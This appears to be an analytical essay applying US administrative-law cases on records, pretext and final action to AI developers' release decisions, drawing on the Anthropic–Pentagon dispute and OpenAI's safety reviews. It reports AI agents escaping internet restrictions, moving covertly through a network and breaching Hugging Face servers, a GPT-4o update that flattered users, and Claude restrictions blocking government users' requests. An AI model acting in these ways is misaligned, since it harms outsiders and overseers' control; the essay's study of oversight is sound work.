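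If a member of the safety group read the red-teamer's warning while writing the recommendation, the warning belongs in the record under the "indirectly" reading, even if the chief executive never heard of it. It would be left out under Gavoor and Platt's reading. If only the two engineers saw the warning, it probably doesn't belong in the record even under the "indirectly" reading, since nobody who worked on the decision considered it. It might still be included under the Washington test, because it was directly relevant and adverse, and employees responsible for the model knew about it. A reviewer should prefer that result, because otherwise a company could keep such warnings out of the record by making sure that its safety group never looked at the chat.

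### Completing a record and adding to it

Completing a record means adding material that the agency considered but did not file. Supplementing it means adding outside evidence, such as an expert's statement written for the lawsuit. Hurst notes that judges often confuse the two terms. Gavoor and Platt, who want a narrow record, oppose supplementing it, but even they support completing it, because this only makes the agency produce what it should have filed.

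A trial judge reviewing a Defense Department contract let both sides add whatever evidence they liked, saying it would do no great harm. The appeals court reversed her because she had never found that she needed the extra evidence. The limit on adding evidence exists to stop judges from using it to decide the matter afresh.

Courts differ on which exceptions they allow. The D.C. Circuit accepts new material if the agency deliberately or negligently left out documents that may have hurt its case, if the judge needs background to tell whether the agency considered all the relevant factors, or if the agency explained too little for a court to review the decision. The Ninth Circuit also accepts material that explains technical subjects. Both lists include some cases that are really about completing the record. The only exception the Supreme Court has clearly endorsed is for a strong showing of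 bad faith.

Adding the red-teamer's message would complete the developer's record if staff had considered it before the launch. A statement she wrote afterwards explaining how serious the problem was would supplement the record, as would new test results from the outside researcher who found the mistake on Wednesday. Applied strictly, the record rule would exclude those results from a review of Monday's decision, just as *Chenery* excludes the company's Friday argument about monitoring. The reviewer could still find the mistake if the company's own files showed how it had set up the test. The D.C. Circuit's exception for background might also let the researcher explain what a competent tester would have noticed in those files.

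### Questioning the decision-maker

A reviewer might ask the chief executive whether she knew about the warning, though American courts rarely allow the equivalent question to a government official. In *United States v. Morgan*, a 1941 Supreme Court case, lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he set fees at a stockyard, including how much of the evidence he had read and which subordinates he had consulted. The Court said he should never have been questioned this way, comparing him to a judge, whom nobody may question like that about a ruling.

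Marshall kept that rule in *Overton Park* for decisions with findings made at the time, unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. But Volpe had made no findings, and Marshall thought questioning the officials might be the only way to review Volpe's decision. Brown therefore admitted Volpe's testimony but found that his memory was wrong. The testimony of Volpe's subordinates and the documents from 1969 were more useful.

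*Morgan* would make a written explanation valuable to a developer. If the chief executive had recorded her reasons before the launch, a reviewer following these cases would normally read them and not question her. If she had recorded nothing, the reviewer could ask what she knew about the red-teamer's warning and why she went ahead. OpenAI does not promise to keep an internal record of its chief executive's own reasons, so its chief executive could expect questions under this approach. After what happened with Volpe, the reviewer should also question the two engineers.

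## Pretext and records made after the decision

A developer could properly record its reasons before a launch and still have acted on different ones. The *Chenery* test does not detect this, because a reason written for show passes if the official signs it in time. A complete administrative record does not settle the matter either, since the misleading document belongs in it too. A court that suspects pretext has to compare the stated reason with what the officials did.

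### The census question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, for the first time since 1950. He said he was responding to a December 2017 request from the Justice Department for detailed citizenship data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau's experts had advised against the question because they expected fewer noncitizen households to return the form and thought existing government files would give better data. States, cities and civil rights groups sued.

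The government filed a record that matched Ross's account. It then added a memo in which Ross said he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that papers must be missing, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. The trial judge also let the challengers question officials, but the Supreme Court stopped them from questioning Ross.

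Ross had wanted the question from the time he took office. His staff looked for another agency to request it, first trying the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and the staff settled on voting rights as the reason only later. Ross then personally contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff contributed to the Justice Department's letter, and the Justice Department declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

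In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for two different majorities. He and four conservative justices found that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could reasonably have chosen to add a citizenship question to the census on the evidence before him. Roberts and four liberal justices found that Ross's stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back. The administration soon gave up and printed the forms without the question.

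Roberts accepted that officials come into office with preferences and often have unstated reasons for their decisions as well as stated ones. Ross lost because his only stated reason did not match how he had made the decision. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted that an adequate reason was sincere. He wrote that a suspicious judge could arrange the facts to look like a conspiracy.

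Judges look behind a record under the bad-faith exception, which comes from *Overton Park*. Gavoor and Platt, writing a year before the census ruling, argued that the exception has no basis in the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not authorize courts to add to the record when they distrust an official. Their reading is fair, but the Act also does not require courts to presume that officials act properly. Judges created that presumption, and the exception limits it.

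The disagreement also mattered less in the census case. Roberts thought the trial judge had ordered the extra questioning too early, but that the 12,000 pages later justified the order. Both sides had agreed that those pages belonged in the record, so adding them only completed it. A reviewer who suspects pretext should probably also start by getting the missing papers before questioning anyone's motives.

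### A memo written after the announcement

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the census ruling to a dispute between the US military and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic v. Department of War* is about a government decision to exclude a supplier, not a company's decision to launch a model, but the same sequence of events could easily occur at a developer. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out that sequence in detail.

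In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or else use a different law to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. Events then moved quickly:

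- **Friday 27 February:** President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added, "This decision is final."
- **Monday 2 March:** Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, produced a four-page memo on the risk.
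- **Tuesday 3 March:** Hegseth formally made the designation.
- **Wednesday 4 March:** Michael emailed Anthropic about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here".
- **17 March:** After Anthropic sued, Michael stated in a declaration that its leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation.
- **24 March:** In a second declaration, Michael dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates to the model.

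Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found several independent faults, including retaliation for the company's speech, so the case did not depend on pretext alone.

Lin noted that nearly every document supporting the designation was from 2 or 3 March, or officials had prepared it for the lawsuit. The exception was a contractor's preliminary report from 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence of the supposed risk in it. Before then, the department had vetted Anthropic for eighteen months, given it a Top Secret clearance and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, without recording any supply chain concern. Lin inferred that officials had created the record to justify a conclusion Hegseth had already ordered.

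The government even included in the record a 4 March news article describing an internal message in which Amodei criticized the department. Nothing suggested that Hegseth had known about the message when he made the designation the day before.

Michael's whole memo is an after-the-fact reason if Hegseth decided on 27 February, but it came a day before the decision if he decided on 3 March. Lin thought it was a close question whether the post on X was itself a final decision, and she did not settle it because she found the designation unlawful either way.

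Lin also relied on the government's changing reasons. Michael's main worry in the memo was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic responded with sworn evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new model before deploying it. The government offered nothing to contradict this. It later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and that it feared Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" update.

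Michael had raised the danger of hidden changes in his memo, though less prominently, so *Chenery* would not necessarily bar the government from relying on that danger. Lin treated the switch as evidence about the reason the government had dropped, which was sabotage during a battle. If officials had really feared such sabotage, they would presumably have made it central to their defense of the designation, yet Michael did not mention it in his second declaration, a week after his first.

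The record also contained no discussion of alternatives. The statute allowed the designation only if Hegseth found in writing that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available, and it required him to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He signed a statement that none were available and sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but named no alternatives. One fairly obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government argued in court that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned this in his memo. Lin concluded that Hegseth had stated the required finding without doing the thinking behind it.

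Michael's email of 4 March was outside the administrative record. Lin admitted it under the bad-faith exception, but only after finding significant evidence of pretext within the record, and she said she would have reached the same conclusion without the email. Two days before sending it, Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The government told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said, so it is hard to explain the email by supposing that Michael thought a signed contract would remove the threat.

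### The government's defense

The government argued that Hegseth was entitled to want the designation before anyone had prepared the paperwork for it. It cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), which concerned a program that sent some asylum seekers to Mexico to wait for their hearings. The Secretary of Homeland Security ended the program in June 2021. After a trial judge found his explanation inadequate, the Secretary ended it again in October with fuller reasons. Texas and Missouri said the second decision was a foregone conclusion. The Supreme Court held that the administration's existing preference did not count against a new decision.

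Lin replied that the department in that case had spent six weeks on a question it had already considered once. Michael produced his analysis one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Lin did not say how much time would have been enough. A six-week review can be a formality, but it at least gives someone a chance to find a problem.

*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) records live notes from the July hearing, where the government's lawyer asked for deference on national security. The lawyer argued that a buyer cannot take a frontier model apart to check it, as it could a rifle, and that each update might contain a new hidden restriction. The department therefore had to trust its supplier, the lawyer said, and it had lost that trust because Anthropic refused the contract term, took the dispute to the press and, through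 one of its executives, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The worry about hidden restrictions is reasonable, but the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model.

The government also argued that its procedural mistakes were harmless. If Lin disagreed, it wanted her to send the designation back but leave it in force, because the department would probably correct the mistakes and reach the same decision. That prediction may have been right, but it does little to show that the department had an open mind. Lin refused, partly because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more about how the technology worked.

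Another court soon took a view of the same events much more favorable to the department. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a separate 2018 statute, which sends challenges directly to a federal appeals court. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, while the statute before Lin requires an "adversary". The majority found ample support for the department's concern because the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had given little weight to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

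Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's answer to the claim of retaliation. The majority said that the department had kept working with Anthropic while the company argued publicly for years for limits on military AI, and that it acted only when the company refused the contract term. The majority treated the post of 27 February as an announcement of what Hegseth intended to do, and the document of 3 March as his formal decision. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 statute did not authorize the action.

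The majority gives a believable account of why the department acted that week, since Hegseth's deadline expired on 27 February. That account is less convincing as a defense of Michael's memo. In his post, Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Michael repeated that complaint three days later and added the danger of sabotage, which the statute before Lin required. Even if a refused contract term was the department's real reason from the start, the sabotage argument could have been an afterthought.

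Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the department reaffirmed its designation on 3 June and that Anthropic challenged that decision as well. The company lost in September and on 13 October asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides had that appeal paused until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

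### Signs of a late-made record

Roberts and Lin each relied on several oddities together as evidence of pretext. A reviewer of a model launch should do the same, because any single oddity could have an innocent explanation.

The announcement may come before the analysis. A developer might promise customers a Monday release and get its safety group's recommendation the Sunday night before. But companies have to plan launches, and one that has set a date may still be willing to cancel. The group may also have reached its conclusion in an earlier meeting and written it up later. The reviewer should find out whether anyone could still have stopped the launch on Sunday, and whether the group had time to find a reason to stop it.

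If all the supporting documents date from the last day or two before the decision, this matters little when the recommendation summarizes three weeks of test logs, but more when no older records support it. A document written after the decision may be in the file only because staff kept using the same folder, but the company cannot cite it as a reason for the launch. The reviewer also needs technical proof that the dates are genuine. Late disclosure can raise doubts too. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic did not receive the 3 March determination under the 2018 statute until 19 March. Officials sometimes have good reason to withhold sensitive papers, but the government later publicly filed its entire record in the California case.

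Developers may change their reasons when someone challenges them. Often this is honest, and a reviewer who punished it would encourage developers to defend bad test scores. In the Monday example, the company's move from the test score to monitoring is not suspicious in itself. It would look worse if the company then learned that its monitoring missed most misuse and said it had been relying on the model's refusals all along.

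A file may contain the sentence "no safer option was practical" without naming any of the options. Perhaps the staff copied the sentence from a template, or everyone involved knew the options and had discussed them aloud. The reviewer could ask several of them separately what the options were. If they seriously considered releasing the model to a small group first, most of them should remember it.

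The person who wanted the result may also have written the advice. Ross said he was answering a request, but his own staff had helped with it. Michael assessed the risk from a company he was bargaining with, although the department's rules gave that job to its intelligence under secretary. He said his office had taken over such assessments in a reorganization because of its expertise. If a product manager at a developer drafts the safety group's recommendation, the reason may be that they know the model best. The reviewer should check whether the group changed the draft.

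A company's conduct may not fit its stated reason. Suppose it wrote before the launch that monitoring made the model safe, but nobody turned the monitoring on until after the launch. The executives may never have cared about monitoring, or an engineer may have forgotten to turn it on.

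## What counts as the release decision, who makes it and when

A reviewer needs to know which decision is under review, who made it and when before concluding that a reason came too late or that a document is missing from the record. Judge Lin had to consider whether Hegseth decided against Anthropic in his post on X or four days later, when he signed the designation. The decision can be even harder to identify in a model release, because developers often widen access in stages, several people take part, and sometimes nobody announces anything.

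### When an agency's decision is final

The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets people challenge only "final" agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear*, a 1997 Supreme Court case, an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making on the matter, which rules out drafts and tentative views. It must also settle someone's rights or obligations, or have some other legal consequence.

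Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts brought that case after the Fish and Wildlife Service advised another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, to keep a minimum level of water in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish. The government argued that this was only advice because the Bureau would decide how to run the reservoirs. The Court held that the advice was final because the Bureau had legal protection if it complied and risked penalties for harming the fish if it didn't. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Court found that the Commerce Secretary's census report to the President was not final, because the President could still order changes before sending the figures to Congress. Advice can therefore count as a decision, but usually only if the recipient would risk serious consequences by refusing it.

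An agency also cannot escape review just by keeping the power to revise its decision. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps had determined that a peat company's land contained protected waters. The Corps could revise the determination if new information came up, but the Court said that was true of many agency decisions.

The first condition, that somebody with authority has said yes, carries over to AI fairly easily. The second does not, because a launch rarely settles anybody's legal rights. A reviewer could instead ask whether the step exposes people or outside computer systems to a risk that no earlier recorded decision covered.

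### Which steps should need recorded reasons

A general launch clearly passes this test, though the date of the decision can be uncertain. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September, two days before the launch. The reasons should date from the approval. A better cut-off for evidence is when users get access, because the company can still cancel until then. A warning that reached the company on 2 September would therefore belong in the record.

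A limited preview also counts as a release decision. A company might trust thirty security firms with a model that it would not give to the public, so its reasons for the preview would not justify a general launch. It should record new reasons each time it widens access, even if they are only a short account of what it learned from the preview.

Internal use is harder to classify as a release because staff can withdraw the model at any time and no customer sees it. But unreleased models can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal-only research model was the main driver of the attack, and that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a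 report by two advocacy groups that follow OpenAI's restructuring, notes that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers internal deployment while its *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly does not. A developer should record its reasons when it first lets a model work on company systems or reach the internet, and again when it gives the model much wider permissions, but it need not do so for every experiment.

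An update to a live model should count as a release if it changes the model, its tools or its safeguards so much that the earlier tests no longer describe what people are using. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that some testers had thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because other tests and users' reactions looked good. That may well be accurate, but users had only OpenAI's own account to rely on. If a company doesn't announce such a change, users don't even have a launch announcement to compare with later explanations. For small fixes, a developer could write a standing rule for which changes need no new review, and log each use of it.

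The hardest case is a choice to continue testing after a warning. OpenAI's agents first got past its internet restrictions on 26 May, according to a letter from Representative Casar (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and Casar says OpenAI's security systems raised another alert the next day. According to Not For Private Gain, the company patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

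A court would probably not treat the on-call judgment as final agency action. The Act covers failures to act, but the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that a judge can compel only a specific step that the law requires. A safety reviewer should be less strict and count the judgment as a decision, because carrying on left outsiders exposed to a danger that staff had been warned about. The restart on 7 July is an even clearer decision, because somebody had to turn the tests back on.

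Monitoring tools raise many false alarms, and staff who had to write a full justification for each would soon be pasting in the same paragraph. Recording reasons makes sense when a warning suggests that a model has got outside the limits set for it. A few lines would be enough to say what the alert showed, who decided to continue, why, and what would make them stop. Casar also asked OpenAI what level it had assigned the models under its *Preparedness Framework*, when, and who had classified them. He wrote that the company's first reply had not answered this.

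### Two disputes over OpenAI's safety reviews

*Musk v. Altman*, tried in the spring of 2026, shows how hard it is to reconstruct a clearance years later. Elon Musk accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others of betraying the company's charitable purpose by turning it into a business. Part of the evidence concerned whether Altman had been honest about safety reviews, and it involved two separate events that people sometimes confuse.

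Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in its Bing search engine. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review such uses. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi describes the same excerpt but says that Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test. If Altman gave permission, he made a release decision. If Microsoft acted alone, OpenAI may not have made one, although it could be at fault for not noticing. A dated note from whoever gave permission would settle this, and the joint board's minutes would show whether it had approved the test.

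Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, checked and found that it had approved only one.

The other event concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later model that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026) reports that she said no when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and testified that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*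 (2026).

Hagey earlier reported that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that the head lawyer denied giving that advice. Windows Central describes a screenshot, reportedly from Murati's Slack channel, in which Altman passed on the lawyers' supposed view. The screenshot would be good evidence that Altman made the claim, but not that any lawyer had agreed.

Natasha McCauley, a director who voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and resigned after he returned, also gave recorded testimony. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. According to a news story reposted by SarkariForms, she said Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". The story appears to confuse the claim about GPT-4 Turbo with the Indian test, which was of GPT-4.

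Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in person the same day. She said the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products, and that she left after learning it would dissolve her team. Her testimony might explain why someone would want to skip a review, but it is weak evidence that anyone skipped a particular one.

Altman defended his honesty in general terms, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported. When Musk's lawyer then asked again whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered "I do not think so", according to DW. Altman did not say in either answer what Kwon had told him. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the case was about OpenAI's change to a for-profit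 business, so the result does not show who was right about the clearance.

Murati's account seems more credible. She now runs a competing AI company, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. Kwon had little reason to contradict his boss. An honest misunderstanding is still possible. For example, a lawyer might say that the agreement with Microsoft did not require a joint review, and an executive might hear that no review was needed.

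Kwon could have prevented most of this with a short email naming the model version, the review it could skip, the rule that allowed this and the reason. Murati could have read it before deciding what to do. The email would not have shown whether skipping the review was wise, whether lawyers were the right people to decide, or whether the review took place. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, while AI Directory reports that Murati sent the model to the board anyway. A reviewer would need the board's own dated record to establish whether the review happened.

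David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofit governance, was asked to assume the lawyer's version was true. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. A court applying *Chenery* would take much the same view of an agency.

### Delays without public reasons

Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, told the same jury that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." He said it had held up a model many other times by requesting more information before a final review, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, calls this encouraging but points out that the public does not know when the committee used its powers or why.

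A company should record why it delays a model, even though nobody gets a risky model in the meantime. If the model comes out later, the reason for the delay is some of the most useful evidence about the launch. Suppose the committee held a model back in March because its monitoring missed too much misuse, and the company launched it in May. A reviewer would want to know whether engineers had improved the monitoring or the committee had stopped asking for improvements. An informal request for data can raise the same question, so the company should keep those requests and the answers too.

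OpenAI has sometimes said publicly why it held a model back. In September 2026 it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A company may have good grounds to keep the details private, especially if they describe a weakness that others could exploit, but it can still record its reasons internally.

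### Whose reasons count when several people decide

The government was also involved in OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Altman told staff on 24 June that the model would go first to a small group of partners because the Trump administration had asked for this. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) cites *The Information*, which had seen a memo from Altman saying that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later and called the limited release the fastest way to get there. Reuters traced the request to talks with two White House offices. Neither OpenAI nor the White House had commented publicly yet.

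It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Earlier that month, the administration had used an emergency export control order to make Anthropic take its Mythos model offline. Like the wildlife service's advice in *Bennett*, a request that is not formally binding can largely determine what the recipient does.

OpenAI limited the release because the government asked it to, but that request does not explain why OpenAI thought the model was safe enough to give to anyone. The officials who approved a customer may have assessed only that customer and not how well the safeguards worked. The reviewer should therefore look to the government to explain the choice of customers and to OpenAI to explain its judgment about the model. If OpenAI later described the limited preview as its own safety precaution, Altman's memo would be evidence against that.

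Inside the company, an adviser's reasons should count only if the person with the final say adopted them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides, so the group's role resembles the Commerce Secretary's in *Franklin*. If the chief executive signs "approved for the reasons above" under the group's recommendation, a reviewer can normally treat those reasons as the chief executive's. A chief executive who rejects the recommendation, or accepts it for a different reason, needs to write down their own reasons.

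The Safety and Security Committee is different because it can halt a release. Courts have dealt with a comparable problem at the Federal Election Commission, which has six members and needs four votes to pursue a complaint. When a three-to-three split ends a case, the D.C. Circuit has looked at the reasons of the members who voted not to proceed, because their votes controlled the outcome. A developer could similarly require anyone who could have stopped the launch alone to record why they let it go ahead. A committee that chose not to examine a launch could record that choice, along with what it had been told and when. Senator Blumenthal (2026) had to ask OpenAI when the committee learned of the Hugging Face breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

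People with this power may agree to a launch for different reasons. In the Monday example, suppose the chief executive approved the model because of its low biology score, while a board committee with a veto let it proceed because it trusted the monitoring. When the researcher refutes the score on Wednesday, only the committee's reason still holds. The launch needed the chief executive's approval too, and the company could not later attribute the committee's reason to her, because she had not relied on it.

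## Which later statements by a developer should count

Developers explain their launches in system cards, answers to reporters, edited blog posts and occasional apologies. A strict reviewer, applying the majority's rule in *Regents*, would count a later explanation only if it rested on a reason from the time of the decision. The table sorts later statements into five kinds, using the Monday launch as the example.

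| What the developer says after Monday | What a strict reviewer does | What record would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of earlier documents: "Our safety group recommended release because of the low biology score." | Compares it with the recommendation and counts it if they match | A recommendation that is missing, altered or different |
| Elaboration: "That score reassured us because a novice would need the skills we tested." | Counts it as a fuller account of the recorded reason | A note showing that the chief executive approved the launch for some other reason |
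| New reason: "Our monitoring would have caught any misuse." | Disregards it for Monday, but may count it toward a new decision on Friday | A note from before the launch in which the chief executive relied on monitoring |
| New reading of the company's own rule: "Our framework never required a biology test for this kind of model." | Reads the rule independently and gives the company's view no extra weight | Drafts or past decisions in which the company read the rule this way before it had anything to gain |
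| Admission of error: "We set up the test badly." | Accepts the admission, but checks the explanation that comes with it | Logs and messages showing what staff knew, and when |

One document can contain several of these, so the reviewer has to go through it claim by claim. Some claims explain something other than the launch, such as why the company published no system card.

### Cards that came late or not at all

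Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to subscribers and developers on 25 March 2025 and to free users a few days later. It did not publish a model card, Google's term for a system card, until 16 April. In between, a Google product director told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model for safety and had people attack it.

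A late model card can still be a good summary, because the relevant date is when Google ran the tests. If Google's files contain results from before 25 March and a note that somebody approved public access because of them, a strict reviewer would count the card despite the delay. Any tests from April could only help justify keeping the model available. The "experimental" label explains why Google published the card late, but not why it thought the model was safe for the public to use in March.

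Google gave two different answers about a launch in February 2026, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

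When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had done further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

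The two answers are compatible, since a company may run tests that it thinks its rules don't require. Google would have to support the first by showing which model was running on 12 February. The second would count as a summary if Google had results dated before then, and as a new reason if it ran the evaluations after people started asking.

OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released to outside developers on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller explanation on X. He wrote that it offered no new ways of interacting with a model, was no more intelligent than OpenAI's o3, and did about as well as GPT-4o on standard safety tests.

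Heidecke's comparison with o3 elaborates on what the spokesperson had said. OpenAI launched o3 two days after GPT-4.1 but had announced o3 in December, so staff could easily have made the comparison before GPT-4.1's release. But the comparison is a reason for not publishing a system card. Only the safety tests could help explain why OpenAI thought it could release GPT-4.1, and Heidecke did not say when the company had run them.

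OpenAI published the current *Preparedness Framework* the day after it launched GPT-4.1. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. For a later model, a one-line note from the group, dated before the launch, would be better evidence than a spokesperson's answer to a reporter, because it would show that someone with authority had considered the question by then.

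### An apology with an explanation attached

OpenAI published two accounts of a GPT-4o update that caused the model to flatter users. On 29 April 2025, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It first mentioned testers' doubts about the update in a longer post on 2 May. OpenAI also wrote there that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main signal that limited flattery. It had no launch test for flattery, and it called its decision to release the update "the wrong call".

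A strict reviewer should accept the admission of a mistake in OpenAI's May post, because companies rarely confess to mistakes they didn't make. The explanation needs more checking. OpenAI says it chose good test results over a few testers' impressions. If a launch note from April mentions the testers' doubts and gives a reason for overriding them, the May post summarizes reasoning recorded at the time, and the company made a considered decision that turned out badly.

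But perhaps the testers wrote their doubts in a feedback form that nobody who approved the launch read. OpenAI might then have honestly reconstructed the choice a week later, after everyone had seen the form. The fault and the remedy would be different in that case, because telling managers to give testers' impressions more weight does not help if the impressions never reach them.

The reviewer should also not treat the second post as more damaging than the first just because it contains more detail. OpenAI told outsiders about the testers voluntarily, and a company that expected such details to hurt it would publish only the first post.

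### The GPT-5.3-Codex card and the missing safeguard

OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex card on 5 February 2026, when it launched the model, so at first sight the card was not late. The dispute is about a note near the end, in which OpenAI explained that one of its safeguards did not apply.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. A table in OpenAI's framework describes that capability, its risks and the required safeguards, which include protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

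The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy, but in the risk column OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a cyberattack.

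In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that this wording was ambiguous. Readers could take it to mean that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project answered that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

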